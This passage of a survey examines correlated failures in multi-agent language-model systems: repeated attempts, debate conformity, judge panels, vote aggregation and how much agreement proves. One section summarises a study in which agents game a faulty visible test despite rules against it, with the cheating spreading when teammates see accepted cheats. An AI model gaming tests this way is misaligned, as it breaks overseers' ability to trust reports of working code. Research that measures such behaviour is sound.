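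Repeating the grading also doesn't show whether a judge is correct, because a consistent judge can make the same mistake on every attempt. *ProbeAgent* reports 225 repeated gradings of reference solutions across 72 environments that use a judge, and within each environment the score was the same every time.

Language models can help narrow the search for faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues' audit method flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the Terminal-Bench developers eventually repaired, but it also flagged about 15 others. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy because the repairs were chosen partly using it. On the Harbor-Index tasks, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the method's 14 flags but also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

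If replacing one component while keeping the same model makes the failures disappear, the original component is a likely cause. Buchanan and colleagues tested time limits this way. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2. Most of the gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as much time, so it had come mainly from a difference in speed under a shared time limit.

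Swapping can also locate a fault inside a large shared project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The agents worked on different parts of one shared codebase, so they were not independent attempts at the same task. This went well until they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

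Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it didn't, the agents could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required testing files in pairs.

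A swap is convincing only with enough repeated attempts. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time in a healthy environment, three attempts after a successful repair will still all fail 34% of the time. The chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only at nine attempts. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, repeated runs of one configuration varied so much that comparing one run before a change with one run after it would have shown little.

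Logging the pages, package versions, tool responses and error messages that each attempt received lets researchers compare failed attempts with successful ones. If 2 of 20 attempts that read a certain page succeed, compared with 14 of 20 that never saw it, the page may have caused some of the failures. But the attempts may have found the page only because they had already misunderstood the question. Repeating those attempts with the page replaced would distinguish between the two explanations.

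*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses a program that sorts failures by cause. It retries an attempt after a dropped connection or a provider's error, but not after a poor solution when the environment was working. It also records why earlier attempts failed, and reports results with and without retries. If it didn't separate these causes, a service outage would look like a lack of ability, and retrying poor solutions would inflate the agent's score.

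In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that lines up the logs of two runs and marks where their actions diverge. They applied it to 2,500 runs of coding agents, including runs of the same model in different harnesses. The list of files an agent opened was too coarse to separate successful runs from failed ones, but the functions it chose to change were more informative. Logs that record only file names may therefore miss the relevant difference.

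Developers can also break a component on purpose and count how many attempts fail. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) provides a container for studying how agents behave when something goes wrong. It can make the network seem unreliable, hide a file or remove a software package that a program needs. It can also intercept requests to chosen websites and return prepared pages, which would let developers test the effect of planted information. Several runs can face the same fault in parallel.

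Suppose nine of ten attempts normally succeed, but none do when a simulated outage takes down the search service. The service is then a single point of failure. If it is down for 1% of batches, all attempts will fail in at least about 1% of batches. If six of the ten still succeed during the simulated outage, some attempts can get the information another way, and real outages will make whole batches fail much less often.

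An agent can notice an outage more easily than a tool that works but gives poor answers. In one of their tasks, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a specialist model for astronomy questions that was less accurate than the agents' own model, so the right decision was to ignore it. Attempts that all trust such a tool will share its errors, even though nothing in the log looks broken.

### What separate sources cost

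Using separate environments can reduce the chance that every attempt fails far more than adding attempts does. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, four attempts in one environment all fail about 1.01% of the time. If two of them run in a second environment that shares no faults with the first, all four fail only about 0.03% of the time. Even two attempts, each in its own environment, do slightly better than four in one, because the two fail together 1% of the time.

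Agents that read the same document also share its errors. If each page is right 90% of the time and agents read perfectly, agents that all read the same page are right 90% of the time, however many there are. Three agents that read independent pages and take a majority vote are right 97.2% of the time. This requires two more searches and checking that the pages don't all copy from the same original.

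A second environment takes more work because someone has to build it, update it and investigate when the two give different results. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and can lead to maintenance errors. A second test suite also takes more work, and it may repeat the same fault if both suites are written from a faulty specification. If the specification is ambiguous, asking the user what they meant usually takes less work than having agents work from several interpretations.

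Components that look separate may also share a part that nobody considered. Nuclear plants use pumps with different kinds of drive so that a fault in one kind doesn't stop them all. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, a motor-driven and a turbine-driven pump both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The NRC found no similar failure across different kinds of these pumps between 2006 and 2020, so using different drives does seem to protect against most shared causes of failure. Two agents from different developers may likewise depend on the same search provider, package repository or cloud region.

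## What happens to independence when agents see each other's work?

Separate containers and copies of the code keep attempts from affecting each other, but developers often connect their agents on purpose. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. Agents can also share a code repository or a store of notes. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a research team in which one agent reads academic papers and another studies an industry. If the first notes an important researcher's name, the second can immediately look into that researcher's company. The guide also warns that agents with a shared store may investigate the same lead twice.

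When agents read each other's work, their results can stop being independent given the task. Suppose three agents each solve a task half the time. If they work separately, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the second and third adopt the first one's result, that falls to 50%, the same as for a single attempt. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, so the loss doesn't show up in average scores.

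### The Ringelmann law

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how much variety remains when agents see each other's work. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together each contributed less as the group grew.

Their law starts from the Kish formula, but replaces the error correlation with a measure of how alike the agents' answers are. This likeness may shrink as the team grows, in proportion to N^(−β). The effective number of answers from N agents is then

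N_eff = N/[1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)].

The constant c sets the overall likeness, and β sets how fast it fades. There are three regimes, shown here for c = 0.5:

- With β = 0, N_eff has a hard ceiling of 1/c, so no team is worth more than two agents.
- With β between 0 and 1, N_eff grows like N^β/c. At β = 0.25, doubling it takes about 16 times as many agents.
- With β = 1, N_eff grows in proportion to N, and a large team is worth two thirds of its nominal size.

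The curve closely fits all 44 combinations of model, task and condition that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried. This is a weak test, because they fitted N_eff/N, which falls roughly like 1/N whenever N_eff barely changes. Predicting N_eff for larger teams from smaller ones is a better test. When the curve was fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, its predictions for teams of up to 30 had an average error of 6% to 12%, depending on the model. The Kish formula with a constant correlation had an error of 7% to 14%, so the curve's second parameter improves predictions only modestly.

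### Real peers, old answers and irrelevant text

In the main experiment, up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question alone and then revised their answers twice. Before revising, they read either the other agents' answers, their own earlier answer presented as if it came from a teammate, or answers to unrelated questions. The table gives the effective number of distinct answers from 30 agents, using the entropy count described earlier.

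| Questions | Other agents' answers | Own earlier answer | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard, four options | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GSM-Hard, arithmetic with large numbers | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

With debate, the fitted ceilings are about 1.2 distinct answers on both multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on arithmetic. Reading real peers' work made the biggest difference on arithmetic, where the number of distinct answers levelled off instead of growing slowly with team size. The curve fitted to the separate first-round arithmetic answers gives about 4.7 distinct answers for 30 agents, so debate removed more than half of the variety.

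Much of the variety lost in debate was among wrong answers. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones on arithmetic after debate and 1.4 after each reread only its own answer. But scattered wrong answers can't win a vote, and debate made them less scattered. All 30 agents gave the same wrong answer on 26% of the arithmetic problems after debate, compared with 3% after rereading.

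Debate doesn't explain the low numbers on multiple choice, because agents already agreed before it began. On MMLU-Hard, 97% of pairs of agents gave the same answer before reading each other's work, and 94% did after debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna state that separate sampling has zero correlation by construction, so 30 separate attempts count as 30 independent ones. But the correlation is zero only when the task is held fixed. Across tasks, the first-round results on MMLU-Hard had an error correlation of 0.96, so 30 separate attempts count as only 1.04 independent ones for estimating average accuracy.

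The effective counts were even lower for stronger models. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning solved 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions alone, and five debating copies had an effective count of only 1.02. Part of this overlap is harmless, since accurate agents agree because they are right, and the law doesn't correct for accuracy. Debating teams drawn from three model families had only slightly higher counts than same-model teams, with 1.34 versus 1.12 on MMLU-Hard and 2.25 versus 1.79 on arithmetic.

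### Why peers and rounds multiply

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the convergence with a model of conformity. Suppose most agents already give the most common answer. In each round, every dissenter reads k peers, and each peer with the common answer has a probability α of winning the dissenter over. A dissenter then holds out for a round with probability of about (1 − α)^k, and for τ rounds with probability (1 − α)^(kτ). If a₀ is the share of pairs that agree at the start, the share that agree after τ rounds is about

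1 − (1 − a₀)(1 − α)^(kτ).

The number of peers each agent reads and the number of rounds affect agreement only through their product. With a₀ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, agreement rises to 94% whether each agent reads four peers for three rounds or two peers for six.

The prediction held fairly well for ten agents on arithmetic. Those two schedules, each with a product of 12, led to 66% to 69% agreement, while schedules with a product of 2 led to 48% to 54%. It held less well on MMLU-Hard, where agreement ranged from 86% to 97% among schedules with a product of 4. The model also assumes that agents never abandon the most common answer, but on arithmetic, 37% to 46% of the agents that started with that answer had abandoned it by the third round.

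### Corrections, second looks and votes

Agents do correct one another. In ten-agent debates on arithmetic, 8.8% of agents went from wrong to right between the first and third rounds, and only 0.5% went from right to wrong. On MMLU-Hard, the figures were 4.5% and 2.5%. Correct majorities were also more persuasive than wrong ones, converting 79% of wrong agents on arithmetic and 89% on MMLU-Hard, while wrong majorities converted 24% and 60% of right agents.

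However, agents improved about as much without any peers.

| Questions | One attempt | Vote of 30, own earlier answer | Vote of 30, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 28.2% | 26.4% |

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that most of the gain comes from re-evaluation, or looking at the question again. Their prompt may exaggerate this effect because it had agents write the answer before the reasoning, so they couldn't build on their written reasoning until the second round. On arithmetic, debating agents also read about 13 times as much text.

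*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple vote on the agents' first-round answers. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks with a vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate, while a single agent averaged 72.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. The vote's lead with Qwen depends heavily on two mathematics benchmarks. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, while two rounds of debate scored 76%, worse than a single agent. On the other five, two rounds of debate averaged slightly higher than the vote.

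To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each answer, and add one to an answer's weight each time the agent sees it. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the five first answers are right, every agent's weights become 7 and 3, and its chance of being right rises to 70%. If only one is right, the weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40%. Averaged over all outcomes, it stays at 60%. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

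The vote's accuracy falls slightly in this example, from 68.3% on the first answers to 66.7% after one round. All five agents have updated on the same five answers, so their next answers are no longer independent.

The model doesn't account for right answers sometimes being more persuasive than wrong ones, as they were in the transition figures. When Choi and colleagues locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%. But that requires knowing which answers are correct, in which case the system could just return one. More realistic versions, which steered agents towards the majority, reached about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

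An agent that joins the majority hasn't necessarily changed its reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models after they gave up an answer under pressure from their peers. Three of them still represented the premise behind their original answer.

All of these debate results come from models much weaker than the best of December 2026.

### Groups that generate ideas

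Loss of variety matters most when several agents are used to produce different ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents, mostly running DeepSeek-V3, that discussed 20 research topics and wrote more than 10,000 proposals. As groups grew from three to seven agents, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 1.03 to 0.47 per agent, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

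The score per agent exaggerates the problem. Each discussion produced one proposal, and the score compares proposals from separate discussions, so there is little reason to expect the score to double when each discussion has twice as many participants. But the total score rose only slightly, which suggests that the extra participants added few new ideas.

The roles assigned to agents made a larger difference. Groups of junior researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for experts from different fields. A language model rated the quality of the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Chen and colleagues attribute the experts' lower variety to expertise combined with hierarchy, because senior roles didn't reduce variety when all agents discussed as equals.

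Contact can also widen a search if agents use it to divide up the work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while separate agents assigned to particular sections of code found 21. The connected agents used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. Within the sections assigned to the separate agents, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both covered more than either did alone.

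### Cheating that spreads

Contact between agents can also spread a failure that would be rare in separate attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

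Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, Vaid examined the code and found that every cheating agent had written its own cheat, so a check for duplicated text would have missed the connection between them.

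At these rates, seeing each other's work makes it much more common for every agent to cheat. If four agents each cheat 7% of the time and never see each other's work, all four cheat on about 0.002% of tasks. If they instead work alone at first and then read the record, where one accepted cheat leads each honest agent to cheat 94% of the time, all four end up cheating on about 21% of tasks.

The effect of seeing a single accepted cheat varied between models. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 86% cheated after seeing one, compared with 9% of those that saw none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

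A cheat could also spread after the system had rejected it, because the rejected code still showed how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a common cause in the prompt, a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who didn't get it cheated in 4 of 68.

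Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

### Keeping attempts separate

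The evidence best supports **a first round without contact**. Debate usually starts with separate answers, so saving them for a vote or a verifier takes almost no extra work. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a vote on those answers usually did about as well as debate or better. Chen and colleagues found that discussions began with more varied ideas if the agents first wrote down their own without seeing anyone else's. But separation can't make agents with the same model and prompt think differently. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

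**Sparse links**, which let each agent read only a few others, have weaker support. In the conformity model, they slow convergence, but extra rounds offset this. Choi and colleagues found that debates with sparse links were about as accurate as fully connected ones, but less accurate on average than a vote. Splitting a discussion into subgroups helped DeepSeek-V3 agents keep criticising each other's ideas, but made o1-mini agents' proposals less varied. The roles also differed in that comparison, so the model may not explain the different results. Vaid's networks differed in how their links were arranged, but every agent had six neighbours, so we can't tell from them whether fewer neighbours would have slowed the cheating.

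**Sharing facts but not conclusions** is a plausible approach, but these studies did not test it. An agent could tell others which file contains a setting, or that a test expects the wrong value, without showing them its solution. The others would save time without copying mistakes in that solution. Vaid's warnings come closest to a test. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced this to 12, and two such messages reduced it to 2. But these agents could still see the cheat, and the warnings contained an instruction as well as a fact. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

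Agents may also fail to use the facts they receive. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents could share opinions as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether withholding opinions would have helped. A shared fact can also be wrong, in which case it misleads every agent that relies on it.

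## How much does agreement among attempts prove?

Suppose five attempts at a yes-or-no question all answer yes, and nobody can check the answer directly. How much their agreement should raise confidence depends on how often all five would agree on a wrong answer.

### Five attempts that agree

Let yes and no be equally likely beforehand, and let each attempt be right with probability a = 0.8, whichever answer is true. If the attempts err independently, all five are right with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.328, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.0003. By Bayes' rule, a unanimous answer is right with probability

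0.8^5/(0.8^5 + 0.2^5) = 99.9%.

Now suppose that on a share c of questions, something misleads every attempt into the same wrong answer, while on the rest the attempts err independently as before. For N attempts, the probability becomes

(1 − c)a^N / [(1 − c)a^N + (1 − c)(1 − a)^N + c].

| Share of questions with a shared error | 1 attempt | 3 agree | 5 agree | 10 agree | 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
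| 0 | 80% | 98.5% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 79% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 53% |
| 5% | 76% | 89% | 86% | 67% | 18% |

If attempts share an error on 5% of questions and are otherwise independent and 80% accurate, five unanimous attempts are right 86% of the time, and unanimity among more attempts lowers confidence. Twenty attempts without a shared error would all be right only about 1% of the time, so a shared error becomes the likelier explanation when all twenty agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography, and finds that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

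Confidence falls so far in the table because the table assumes that nothing makes the attempts right together. In practice, many questions are easy enough for every attempt to get right. Suppose every attempt is right on 60% of questions, a shared error misleads every attempt on 5%, and the attempts err independently on the remaining 35%. If five attempts agree, they are right 93% of the time. If an unlimited number agree, they are right 92% of the time (0.60/0.65).

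Agreement can even be worthless as evidence. Take the agent from the earlier sections, for which half the questions are easy and half are hard. On two-option questions, its attempts are all wrong as often as they are all right, so five matching answers still have a 50% chance of being correct.

### Nine judges that agree

Kohli's nine judges, all weaker than the best models of December 2026, were together worth about 2.2 independent votes. On the main dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs.

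To estimate how often a majority of independent judges would have been right, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated 10,000 votes on each pair, drawing each judge's answer independently. The simulated majority was right 94.0% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real majority.

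All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99.99%. A single judge was right 67.5% of the time on average. Two independent judges with that accuracy, whose errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, would be right on 89.6% of the pairs where they agreed, and three would be right on 97.3%. A unanimous verdict from the nine judges was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones.

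Kohli found similar overlap in three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority | Best judge | Majority, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

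Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature hardly changed the result on the main set, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers, so agreement between two companies' models isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

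Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the 22-point gap to shared difficulty. But the simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a pair that people find easy may still be hard for models. The other 93% may therefore include a lot of shared difficulty.

### Contested labels and the human comparison

Kohli counted the most common label among 100 people as the right answer, although fewer than 80% of them chose it on most pairs. On 51 pairs, no judge chose that label, and 36 of these were in the most disputed third of the dataset. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of these answers are presumably defensible, so the 90.9% may understate how often a unanimous panel was reasonable.

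But contested labels don't explain all of the overlap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The effective number was even lower on the task of choosing the better AI response, which has fixed right answers.

Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the first three tasks. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels per item from the 100 collected, treating the people as interchangeable rather than following the same ten across items. The comparison also favours people because their majority sets the answer key. All nine models can be wrong about an item, but when most people choose the same label, that label counts as right. The true difference between people and models may therefore be smaller.

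### Weighting judges without an answer key

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight, which wastes information if some are more accurate. In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate the weights when nobody knows the right answers. The analyst starts with the majority's answers as a provisional key and estimates each judge's error rates from it. The analyst then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, which gives a better key, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

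On a two-option question, a judge that is right with probability p, whichever option is true, gets a vote with weight ln[p/(1 − p)]. A judge with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 70% accuracy has 0.85, so the better judge outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three.

Adding these weights amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the votes are independent given the true answer. If one judge is a copy of another, the same evidence is counted twice. Shared errors can also corrupt the answer key. If three of five judges always make the same errors, they outvote the other two, so their errors are recorded in the key as correct answers and the other two judges look inaccurate.

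In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene weighting lowered accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 70.7% but raised it on the explanation task from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of that task's gap to independent judges. Weights based on the judges' measured accuracy made almost no difference. Weights based on their error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on the AI-response task but lowered accuracy on the explanation task to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that no stable method closes more than 11% of the gap.

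### Learning which judges err together

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the independence assumption with a model that physicists use for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Given the true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

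exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. A larger hⱼ makes judge j more likely to vote yes. A positive Wⱼₖ makes judges j and k vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies imply.

If the pair terms W are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that allow for the dependence. If W differs between the two answers, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge votes yes half the time, whatever the truth. When the true answer is no, the votes split about evenly. When it is yes, the judges tend to vote the same way, and the majority is equally likely to vote yes or no. A rule that assumes independence can't extract any information from these votes, however many judges there are. But a lopsided vote is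 evidence for yes, even when the majority votes no, so a rule that looks only at how lopsided the vote is becomes almost always right as the panel grows.

They also construct an example where one judge votes no and two vote yes. Given these votes, the probability that the right answer is yes is 3.8%, but assuming that the judges' errors are independent gives 96.8%, even with the right error rates for each judge. The example is artificial, since two of the judges are usually wrong and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. It shows that assuming independence can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

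The experiments are better evidence of practical value. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. All the rules learned their weights without an answer key.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
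| Ising model, same W for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, W depends on the answer | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Modelling dependence improved on the weighted vote by six to ten points. This weakens Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't help much, though it doesn't contradict Kohli's results, which came from other rules and tasks and measured progress against hypothetical independent judges. Kohli's majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 main pairs, but at least one judge was right on 229 of those, so a better rule could have corrected some of the errors.

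A rule for combining votes would have much less room to improve accuracy when the judges agree. On the 29 pairs where Kohli's judges unanimously chose the wrong label, a rule based only on votes could not help unless it learned that a unanimous vote for a particular label was usually wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which beat every rule on three of Kohli's four tasks.

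### A forecasting crowd

A learned rule can also give weight to a model because its errors are unusual. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without web search to estimate the probability of statements from a prediction market. The main test used 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended. Douven fitted a weighted combination of the 15 forecasts to 160 older questions, then applied it to the 94.

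The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with each outcome coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The plain average of the models scored 0.313, and the weighted combination scored 0.241, better than any single model. Models whose errors were least like the others' tended to have larger weights, positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy had almost no relationship to weight (−0.08). Nine models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

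Douven interprets this as evidence that the combination exploits differences between the models' errors instead of picking out experts. But with only 15 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.48 about 7% of the time.

The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of 50% for every question would score 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, so some of the gain may come from more cautious forecasts. Douven found a formula using only two models that scored 0.243, and it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. But caution doesn't explain the whole gain, because the weighted combination ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

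### Consensus as a substitute for verification

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether polling can replace a verifier. Five open-weight models answered yes-or-no questions about common sense, short texts, expert knowledge and future events, and each model answered each question 25 times. No way of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer, although polling required 25 times as many answers.

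One of the methods asks each voter to predict how the others will vote, then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but on average they predicted that 92% would. The method picks "no", which got 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%. That is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The method needs an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake. The models were good at predicting one another's answers, but this didn't reliably identify the correct answer.

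The tests, with 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, were too small to rule out modest gains. A vote raised gpt-oss-20b from 74% to 80% on the text questions, where the margins of error were about eight to ten points either way. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that leading models failed. That selection helps explain why most of the models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

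Models can agree even when there is no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached a κ of 0.35. Since κ already corrects for a shared preference for one letter, these models must have reacted similarly to particular strings.

Agents can also reach such agreement without seeing one another's answers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used the Wason task, a well-known puzzle about how to test a rule. On the familiar version, hiding the other agents' answers barely reduced agreement when the models reasoned before answering. On a disguised version with the same logic, the groups agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong.

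### Where agreement is useful

Agreement can show which answers deserve more trust, even if it doesn't give the right probability that they are correct. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous pairs and 63.1% of the others. Sending every non-unanimous pair to a person would have caught 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have meant reviewing 68% of all pairs.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether its most common answer is right. In the main study, models answered each question 50 times. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. The table shows results for graduate-level science questions with four options. The Claude results come from a smaller check with ten answers to each of 48 questions.

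| Model | Most common answer right, all questions | Right when at least 80% of answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

High agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, which reached it on 77% and 88% of the questions. Models from different developers also made the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong.

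Some of the agreement came from an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions. Shuffling the options between attempts is therefore an easy way to expose false agreement. Ding also found that stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of attempts by 60% without increasing errors, so agreement can be useful for deciding when to stop sampling even where it is a poor reason to trust the answer.

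Developers can measure how reliable unanimous answers are by checking a sample of them. If all 300 answers in a sample are right, the error rate for unanimous answers on similar tasks is probably below 1%.

Some kinds of question need checking even when the judges agree. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often panels agree in accepting deliberately corrupted claims, to decide when judges should consult trusted references. For two kinds of corruption, panels did this about 3 and 18 times as often as expected by chance. For a third kind the ratio was 55, but they did it on only 0.3% of claims, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to the risk.

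Agreement is much stronger evidence when wrong answers rarely coincide. Suppose two independent attempts, each with 40% accuracy, give the same answer. If there are only two possible answers, the shared answer is right just 31% of the time. If there are 50 equally likely wrong answers, it is right 96% of the time. That falls to 64% if one of the 50 accounts for half of the errors.

Liu's contest results fit this pattern. Liu compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. On 30 contest problems, the model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four models raised this to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those solutions. The panel also contained stronger models, so the gain doesn't come from agreement alone. On graduate-level science questions, where the models more often shared one wrong answer,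 the panel gained only 2.6 of a possible 19.7 percentage points.
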